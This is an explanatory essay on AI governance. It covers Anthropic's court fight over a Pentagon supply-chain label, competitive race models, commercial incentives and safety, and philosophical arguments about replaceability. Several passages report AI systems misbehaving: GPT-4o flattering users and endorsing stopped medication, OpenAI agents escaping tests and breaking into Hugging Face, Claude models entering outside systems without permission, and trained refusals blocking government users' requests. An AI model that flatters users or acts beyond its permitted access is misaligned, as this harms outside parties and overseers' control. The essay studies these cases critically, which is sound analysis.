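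The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk under two laws. One is a procurement law that applies only to the Pentagon. The other, a 2018 supply-chain security law, covers the whole government, and Congress passed it with Russian and Chinese technology companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei in mind. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

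Anthropic did not see the Pentagon's reasons until 19 March, ten days after it sued. In a memorandum, Michael accused the company of seeking an "operational veto" and warned that it could disable Claude or secretly alter it during a war. Anthropic answered the charge of sabotage well, replying that it could not reach a model on a classified network and that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly.

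It is a weaker answer to another of the Pentagon's worries, about refusals trained into the model. The appeals court found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in a continuing operation abroad. But TribLive reported that Amodei had said Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the public evidence does not show which is right.

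### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, as the 2018 law requires for challenges. Anthropic brought its other claims in a district court in San Francisco.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military in wartime. It ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September.

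| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Pentagon procurement law | 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Other measures in dispute | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | None |
| Free speech | Government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech | Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
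| Notice and chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Judge struck the measures down | Designation stands |

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. The procurement law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it. An American company that openly insists on a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary, but it clearly counts as a person, and a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could be said to manipulate how the model works. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's wording points to a different kind of threat.

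Lin's case also involved broader restrictions than the Washington case. Hegseth's order would have stopped a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude in its accounts department. That would do nothing to protect military computers, so it looks like punishment. The Washington case concerned only the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work on them, so the government could more plausibly claim to be acting as a customer that had lost confidence in a product.

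The judges also disagreed about motive. Government lawyers argued that refusing a contract term is conduct, not protected speech, according to The Deep Dive's *DOJ Responds to Anthropic in Pentagon Lawsuit, Calls Blacklist ‘Lawful and Reasonable’*. The Washington majority agreed that the refusal, not Anthropic's campaigning for AI regulation, had led to the designation. Lin considered evidence outside the government's official file and concluded that the government was retaliating. Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "ideology" support Lin's reading.

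Finally, the Washington majority trusted the Pentagon's judgement of the danger much more. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. An army has good reason to avoid software that may refuse an order mid-battle. However, such a shutdown can only come from trained refusals or technical faults, which other companies' models also have, and not from a contract clause. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "is unpredictable" even without a kill switch. The government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, and pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines". That prospect distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors,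 but it is a reason to change suppliers, which the Pentagon could have done without calling the company a security risk.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the same hearing (Whitford, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the government's appeal against Lin's March order was still open in October. Under the current rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude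 out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the contractors can use it for everything else.

### What other developers signed

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed in February to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on the night of 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic.

OpenAI's contract also allows "all lawful purposes". The extracts OpenAI published bar the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This excludes very little, because Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. After criticism from the public and some of its own staff, OpenAI added a clause on 2 March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive,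 Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI obtained weaker written limits than Anthropic had asked for, but it may have kept more practical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own filters and the involvement of OpenAI engineers with security clearances. If so, OpenAI can block a request on a classified system, which is closer to an "operational veto" than anything Anthropic described having. That makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon's main concern about Anthropic was technical.

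Google followed in April with an agreement for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. Under the reported terms, Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful operational decisions and had to help adjust its safety filters if the government asked. In May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with companies including Microsoft and Amazon, so within three months of the ultimatum it had several replacements for Claude on terms it preferred.

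### Protests by employees

Employees who objected to Maven in 2018 got most of what they wanted, but later protesters have had less success. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft also fired employees who protested its work for the Israeli military, although the protests probably helped keep attention on the contract it later restricted.

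Anthropic drew unusual support from its competitors' employees during the dispute. In February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the same two uses. Others, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March because she thought the company had not taken enough time to consider questions about surveillance and lethal autonomy. In April, about 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, the day before Google's agreement became public.

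The pressure led OpenAI to rewrite its surveillance clause within days, but it did not make any of these companies give up a Pentagon contract. Google's managers could easily drop Maven in 2018 because it was one small contract. By 2026, Google's competitors were signing Pentagon contracts, and the managers had just seen what happened to a company that refused.

### Should the government or the supplier decide?

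The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. The principle behind this is that elected governments, which voters can remove, should decide how to defend a country. Executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei are not elected. Because so few companies can build a frontier model, a handful of executives could end up setting limits on national defence, and they might choose limits that Anthropic's supporters dislike.

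In a similar case in September 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend coverage of his Starlink satellite internet service so that it could attack the Russian fleet near Crimea with naval drones. He refused because he feared a wider war. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would object to Musk's, although in both cases a businessman put his own judgement above that of a government with a war to fight.

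Anthropic stated its limits in advance, when the customer still had time to find another supplier, whereas Ukraine needed an answer in the middle of an operation and had no real alternative to Starlink. If a company encourages an army to depend on its product and then adds a restriction during a battle, it endangers the people relying on that product. The Pentagon feared new red lines of this kind, but Anthropic's two restrictions were older than its $200 million agreement.

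The democratic principle also doesn't oblige every company to help. A government can decide to build a weapon without having the right to make a particular engineer design it, just as it can go to war without forcing pacifists to fight. In an emergency, a government may have to compel a supplier, but even then it should act under a law passed for that purpose, and courts should be able to review its actions.

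Which branch of government decides also matters. American voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress has not settled when an autonomous weapon may kill or whether AI may combine data that agencies have bought about Americans. Under "all lawful uses", those decisions go to the executive, which wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it. The Pentagon would have a stronger claim to speak for the voters if it were asking Anthropic to respect a decision by Congress.

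The opposing principle is that a supplier may refuse uses it considers wrong or unreliable. This principle is strongest on reliability, because a developer usually knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. An aircraft maker can refuse to certify an engine for a certain altitude without taking command of the air force. But the Pentagon also tests Claude, and it knows more than the developer about the conditions in which soldiers would use the model. If the two disagree about reliability, they could settle some of the argument with trials instead of relying on either side's assurances.

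A moral refusal doesn't need that kind of evidence. Anthropic may decline to take part in mass surveillance even if Claude would do it perfectly, just as a printer may turn down a pamphlet. A moral refusal can also benefit the company. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the court noted evidence that the publicity had also won it customers. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that their app had risen to second place in the App Store.

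The two principles conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon can drop Claude, and Lin's order leaves it free to do so, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and the supplier has to accept the loss. But if the government can also ruin the supplier's unrelated business, few companies will be able to afford to refuse anything, and the military will lose the warnings of the people who know the product best.

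Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of two uses, assuming the Pentagon honoured the contract while it lasted, but the military could still seek the same services from a competitor. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be much more effective, but the democratic objection would also be much stronger, because a few unelected companies would control a national policy. A law against either use would avoid that problem and would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary until Congress repealed it.

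## Does building AI for profit make it less safe?

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about harm a customer might do on purpose. A commercial developer can also cause harm that nobody intends, for instance by releasing a model before testing it properly, or by training it to please people instead of helping them. Critics think the profit motive makes such failures more likely. Defenders reply that unsafe products lose customers. How far each side is right depends largely on whether the harm falls on customers or on other people.

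### Who gains from speed and who pays for accidents

If a company releases a better model six months early, it wins customers and investors. If the model then harms outsiders, they bear most of the cost, which economists call an externality. Courts can order a company to pay compensation, but it can't pay more than it owns, and its shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth.

Suppose, using imaginary figures, that releasing a model early would earn a $600 billion company an extra $10 billion but add a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the gain. But the company can lose at most $600 billion, so its expected loss is only $6 billion and its shareholders can expect to gain $4 billion. Their expected gain is even larger if the victims can't prove which model caused the damage.

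Profit gives a company good reason to prevent the many failures that are quick, obvious and painful for paying customers. If a programming assistant deletes files, for example, its users notice the same day and switch to a competitor. Profit gives much less reason to prevent failures that are rare, slow or hard to trace, or that hurt people who aren't customers.

### A race between two teams

Competition adds to the pressure, because a careful company may lose the market to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The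 winner's *s* is then the probability that its AI works, and 1 − *s* is the probability that it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a competitor succeeds, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its competitors. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

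Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 1.4 for team A and 1.0 for team B, and have an enmity of 1. If A took full precautions, its score would be 0.4. B could beat that with precautions of just under 0.6, which would give it nearly a 60 per cent chance of success instead of none. To stay ahead, A has to cut its precautions. Cutting them to 0.7 raises its score to 0.7, but B can still win with precautions of just under 0.3. The undercutting stops when A's precautions reach 0.4. A's score is then 1.0, which B could match only by taking no precautions and making disaster certain. A wins, as it would have if both teams had taken full precautions, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

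If enmity were 0.5, B would get half the value of A's success and would have less reason to take risks. A could keep its safety level at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues draw the capabilities at random, between 0 and a maximum that reflects how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. With a maximum of 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

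| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the leader tends to be less far ahead of the runner-up. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

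In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows where it stands also knows when cutting corners on safety would help it win. Taken literally, this is a reason not to publish test scores that rank the leading models. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

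### Where profit comes into the model

The model doesn't include profit, so two armies or two universities would behave the same way as two companies if they wanted the prize as badly. Enmity does matter, but a company that loses a market is still far better off than one whose staff and customers die in a disaster. Enmity between companies is therefore probably well below 1 and lower than between hostile states.

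Companies can also lower the risk by agreeing to share profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. Companies then have less to fear from losing the race.

Other assumptions may make the race look more dangerous than it is. One is that a single developer wins at a single moment, whereas real developers release model after model and can learn from small accidents. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds in which a team that ignores safety may suffer a setback. In that model, ignoring precautions wins a short race, but a longer race leaves more time for setbacks. Precautions also don't always slow a developer down. The training that made language models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests also made them much easier to sell.

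There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the race models predict. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. They were playing a game, and executives with lawyers and a board may behave differently. Still, the finding suggests that a company in second place may be a greater safety concern than the leader.

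Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models commercial competition as a race between three companies, each deciding how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one company would destroy the value of all three, but each considers only its own loss. Gan assumes, following a scenario by a forecasting group, that an unrestrained race has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. In the model, such a race takes the companies through the most dangerous stage in 18 months. If they followed a single rule that maximised their combined value, that stage would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent.

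Removing only the contest for the prize would reduce the risk to 12 per cent. If the companies still competed for the prize but counted each other's losses, the risk would be 33 per cent. On these figures, the prize accounts for about two-thirds of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two ways of calculating it. But the figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements, and the prize's share falls to 44 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent. The rule Gan describes doesn't require the companies to care about the public, since an investor who owned all three and wanted only to get rich would slow them down.

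### Flattery in chatbots

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is the best-documented case of commercial incentives affecting a model's behaviour. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found sycophancy in five leading assistants. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one.

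On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users in trials liked it, even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

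OpenAI admitted all of this, but the motive is less certain. That November, The New York Times reported that users in a trial had been more likely to come back every day to the flattering version. A charity that trained a chatbot on the same ratings would probably have produced the same flattery, but it would not have earned more from it. A company whose usage is rising also has less reason to ask why. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which makes time spent in the app more valuable to the company, although it says it does not optimise for that.

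The claims in the lawsuits are more serious and harder to prove. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that the company cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o to release it before a Google product. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by what the company had done since.

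In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, deceptive trade practices and breaches of product liability law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), he accused them of having "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids".

It is very hard to establish how often chatbots cause such harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people, but many of them would have been in danger anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some. To measure the harm, researchers would have to work out what these people would have done without ChatGPT, which is harder than examining the record of one conversation, as a court can.

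### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when hundreds of its agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

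Some of the most damaging details come from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. No court has yet ruled on any of this. The claim about a culture of growth is an inference, and to prove it the state would need evidence such as an email showing that a manager skipped a safeguard to save time. Bonta complains that OpenAI has handed over little that wasn't already public.

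OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This objection has some merit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during tests, because an outside partner had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. Anthropic found three of them in a search it reported nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, but initially missed the fourth.

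Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar failure. In nine of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. It is a government body with no shareholders and nothing to sell, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation for careless testing. But none of these other incidents involved hundreds of agents in an attack lasting more than two days, and similar failures elsewhere do little to excuse negligence.

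### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Letting outsiders inspect a company makes it easier to judge, before an accident, how careful the company is. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot assessment run by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

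Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Models are becoming more capable every few months, so the risk will grow unless the safeguards improve.

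The reviewers worked from Anthropic's report alone. The company could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the risk of catastrophe low but thought the July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

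These reviews count in Anthropic's favour, since few companies in any industry let outsiders publish such criticism. They also show how much depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic writes both the risk report and the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent changes to two thresholds, including the one for automated research.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published voluntary safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024 that set out which dangerous abilities they would test for and what precautions they would take if they found them. Two later revisions are better evidence of competitive pressure than any of the lawsuits, because the companies themselves gave competition as the reason for the changes.

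In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose any such change publicly and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself while competitors pressed ahead.

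That writes the undercutting described in the race model into company policy. But restraint by one company may not be pointless. In Gan's calculations, if one of the three companies slowed to the jointly best pace, the other two would also slow somewhat, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. This is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing does not serve the racer's own interests, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

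### What profit pays for

The first argument for commercial AI is that its revenue can fund safety research, some of which requires access to the most capable models and enough compute to study them. Anthropic, for example, searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work for more incidents like the four it had found, and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. No university could have afforded that. But a company with revenue won't necessarily spend enough of it on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured at that point to a team working on how to control very capable AI. The following year, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that compute.

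Customers reward some kinds of safety too. A hospital will not keep paying for a model that invents doses, and a bank wants one that keeps its clients' data private. This incentive is strong, and it is probably one reason current models make fewer things up than those of 2023. But the hospital has no reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for strangers to use in cyberattacks.

Competition has also given more than a billion people access to capable models, and many of them pay nothing. Delaying these models by a year would have been worse for someone in rural Nigeria with a health question and no doctor nearby, though nobody would have reported the harm as an accident.

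Finally, organisations without shareholders also cut corners, for reasons other than profit. NASA had a launch schedule to keep, and it launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986 although engineers at its contractor had warned that the seals might fail. Seven people died. The Soviet officials responsible for the Chernobyl reactor knew of a dangerous flaw in its design but, to keep it secret, did not explain it properly to the people who ran the reactor.

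Profit is only one source of the pressure to hurry, and moving AI into the public sector would not remove the others. But the leading developers are companies competing for very large profits, and the best evidence that this competition affects safety is what they have written and said about it.

### Employees ask for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it within a day or so. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

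The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two companies would be safer if both slowed down, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead. The employees' testimony deserves some weight because many of them own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

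Their employers risked less by agreeing, because the letter asks for the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune put it, not for a slowdown now. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. He also said the break-in had forced the company to pause its own training, so a developer can stop on its own, at least briefly, if its leaders are worried enough.

Governments need to be involved partly for legal reasons. If competitors agreed among themselves to delay their products, they might break competition law, which exists to stop companies from making deals at their customers' expense.

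### The White House accord

Two months later, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord does not address the speed of AI development. On 3 December the White House said the companies would form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month.

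The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not require the companies to publish what the auditors find. Gan calculates that it would not slow the race at all, because each company would still gain as much from speed. Even if it led all three companies in the model to raise the share of their compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent. The same increase combined with a common limit on speed would cut the risk to 4 per cent.

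This may be too pessimistic about auditors. Gan treats an audit as extra safety research, which leaves out the possibility that a board delays a model because an auditor objects to it. A public promise also has some legal force. California is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly not doing what it told the public it was doing, and a company that ignored its own auditor could face the same charge. But this legal threat works only if someone outside the company learns what the auditor said.

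### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's Dario Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom". His answer has long been a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts the best staff and competitors copy it to keep up. This theory fits the spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023, but not their later loosening. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds everyone up.

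In November 2026 he proposed a law with five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies;
- independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories;
- a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one;
- the government could block training that it considered too dangerous.

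He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a speed limit would make it harder for anyone to overtake the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the leader is Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that the industry should not be left to police itself.

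But parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can pay for an audit, and smaller firms that build on other companies' models would not need one if the law covered only frontier developers. The waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model waiting for release. And if Anthropic were acting purely out of self-interest, it would be odd for it to want the government to be able to block a model, five months after the government forced two of its products off the market. Congress can address the remaining suspicion by writing the thresholds itself and taking evidence from people who don't work for AI companies.

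Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei has found little support outside his own company. The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could resist any bill they pass.

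## Is it wrong to help build such AI if others would build it anyway?

An engineer who thinks an AI programme is harmful may still take a job in it, reasoning that refusing would change little because someone else would do the work. This is called the replaceability argument. Companies use it too when they say that careful developers should lead because reckless ones otherwise will.

### George and the weapons laboratory

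Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, imagined a newly qualified chemist, George, who can't find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but he points out that George's refusal won't close the laboratory, and that the job would go to a chemist with no scruples who would probably push the research faster.

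Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being it produces. They think George should take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams disagrees. He argues that utilitarians hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so they expect George to take the rival's zeal into account like any other fact. But opposing these weapons is part of what George's life is about. If he has to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans change which choice produces the most well-being, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity.

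Williams thought consequences could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his companion case, soldiers in South America are about to shoot twenty captives, but their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, kills one himself. Williams thought the utilitarians were probably right about Jim. He did not settle why the two cases differ, but suggested it may matter that Jim's captives are real people in front of him, not hypothetical, future or distant ones. Most AI engineers are in George's position, though this is less clear once an army is using their product in a war.

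Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, often reply that George is being squeamish and protecting his own moral purity at other people's expense. Williams answers that this adds nothing to their case, because to accept it George would have to treat his moral feelings as mere discomfort, which he will do only if he is already a utilitarian.

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, was not satisfied with this appeal to integrity. People can revise a moral feeling without losing their integrity, for example by deciding that they were too repulsed by animal experiments at first. We can also admire someone's character and still think he chose wrongly. If Jim said he simply couldn't shoot, Glover would see a fine trait that had too strong a hold on him. He would be less forgiving if Jim had read Williams and decided to preserve his integrity rather than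 save nineteen lives.

Integrity also gives George a reason to refuse only because he objects to chemical weapons, so a colleague who never minded them would have no such reason.

### Glover on making no difference

Glover saw that the replaceability argument would also excuse hired killers and concentration-camp guards, since someone else can always be found to do the work. He also thought the argument was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He began by separating the claim that my act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none, which people tend to confuse.

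To answer the first, Glover described a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. He concluded that a person who adds to such a harm is responsible for a fraction of it, however small.

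This doesn't help in George's case, because if his rival would do the same work, George adds nothing. People often respond by asking what would happen if everyone acted like that. Glover thought this response was no better, because the act, described fully, is "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take", and if everyone did that, there would be no more weapons research than before.

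Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the rival who takes the job might not have bothered to do. A principled refusal makes weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job to work slowly, just hard enough to avoid dismissal, would mean years of deceit, which Glover doubted people can keep out of the rest of their lives. Each refusal can also make the next easier, in what he called a spiral.

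Glover admitted that these effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do less harm by accepting the job.

### Parfit on small contributions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit disagreed with crediting each member of a group with a share of the group's total effect. He argued that if a group can save a hundred lives without my help, my joining does no good, whatever share I could claim. On his view, I should compare what happens if I act with what happens if I don't.

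Parfit also argued that tiny effects count when they fall on enough people. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) describes thirsty wounded men in a desert and many helpers who each hold a pint of water. If the helpers pour their pints into a cart, the men share the water equally, so each pint gives each man only a drop. Each helper should still pour. But if the cart is already full, an extra pint spills and helps nobody. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion about imperceptible effects but finds his main arguments for it "highly questionable".

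An AI engineer who brings a project forward by a day contributes to any harm it does, even though nobody will ever trace a particular harm to that day. But if she takes a post that forty equally good people wanted, her work adds nothing, because one of them would have done it.

Parfit once thought that people could act wrongly because of what they did together, even if no single act made a difference. In the 1988 draft he withdrew this claim ("I now believe that the mistake was mine") and went back to judging each act by what the person has reason to expect. On this view, someone whose refusal can do no harm should refuse if there is even "the slightest chance" that enough others will join her. If refusing alone could do harm, she has to estimate what the others will do.

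### Kutz on complicity

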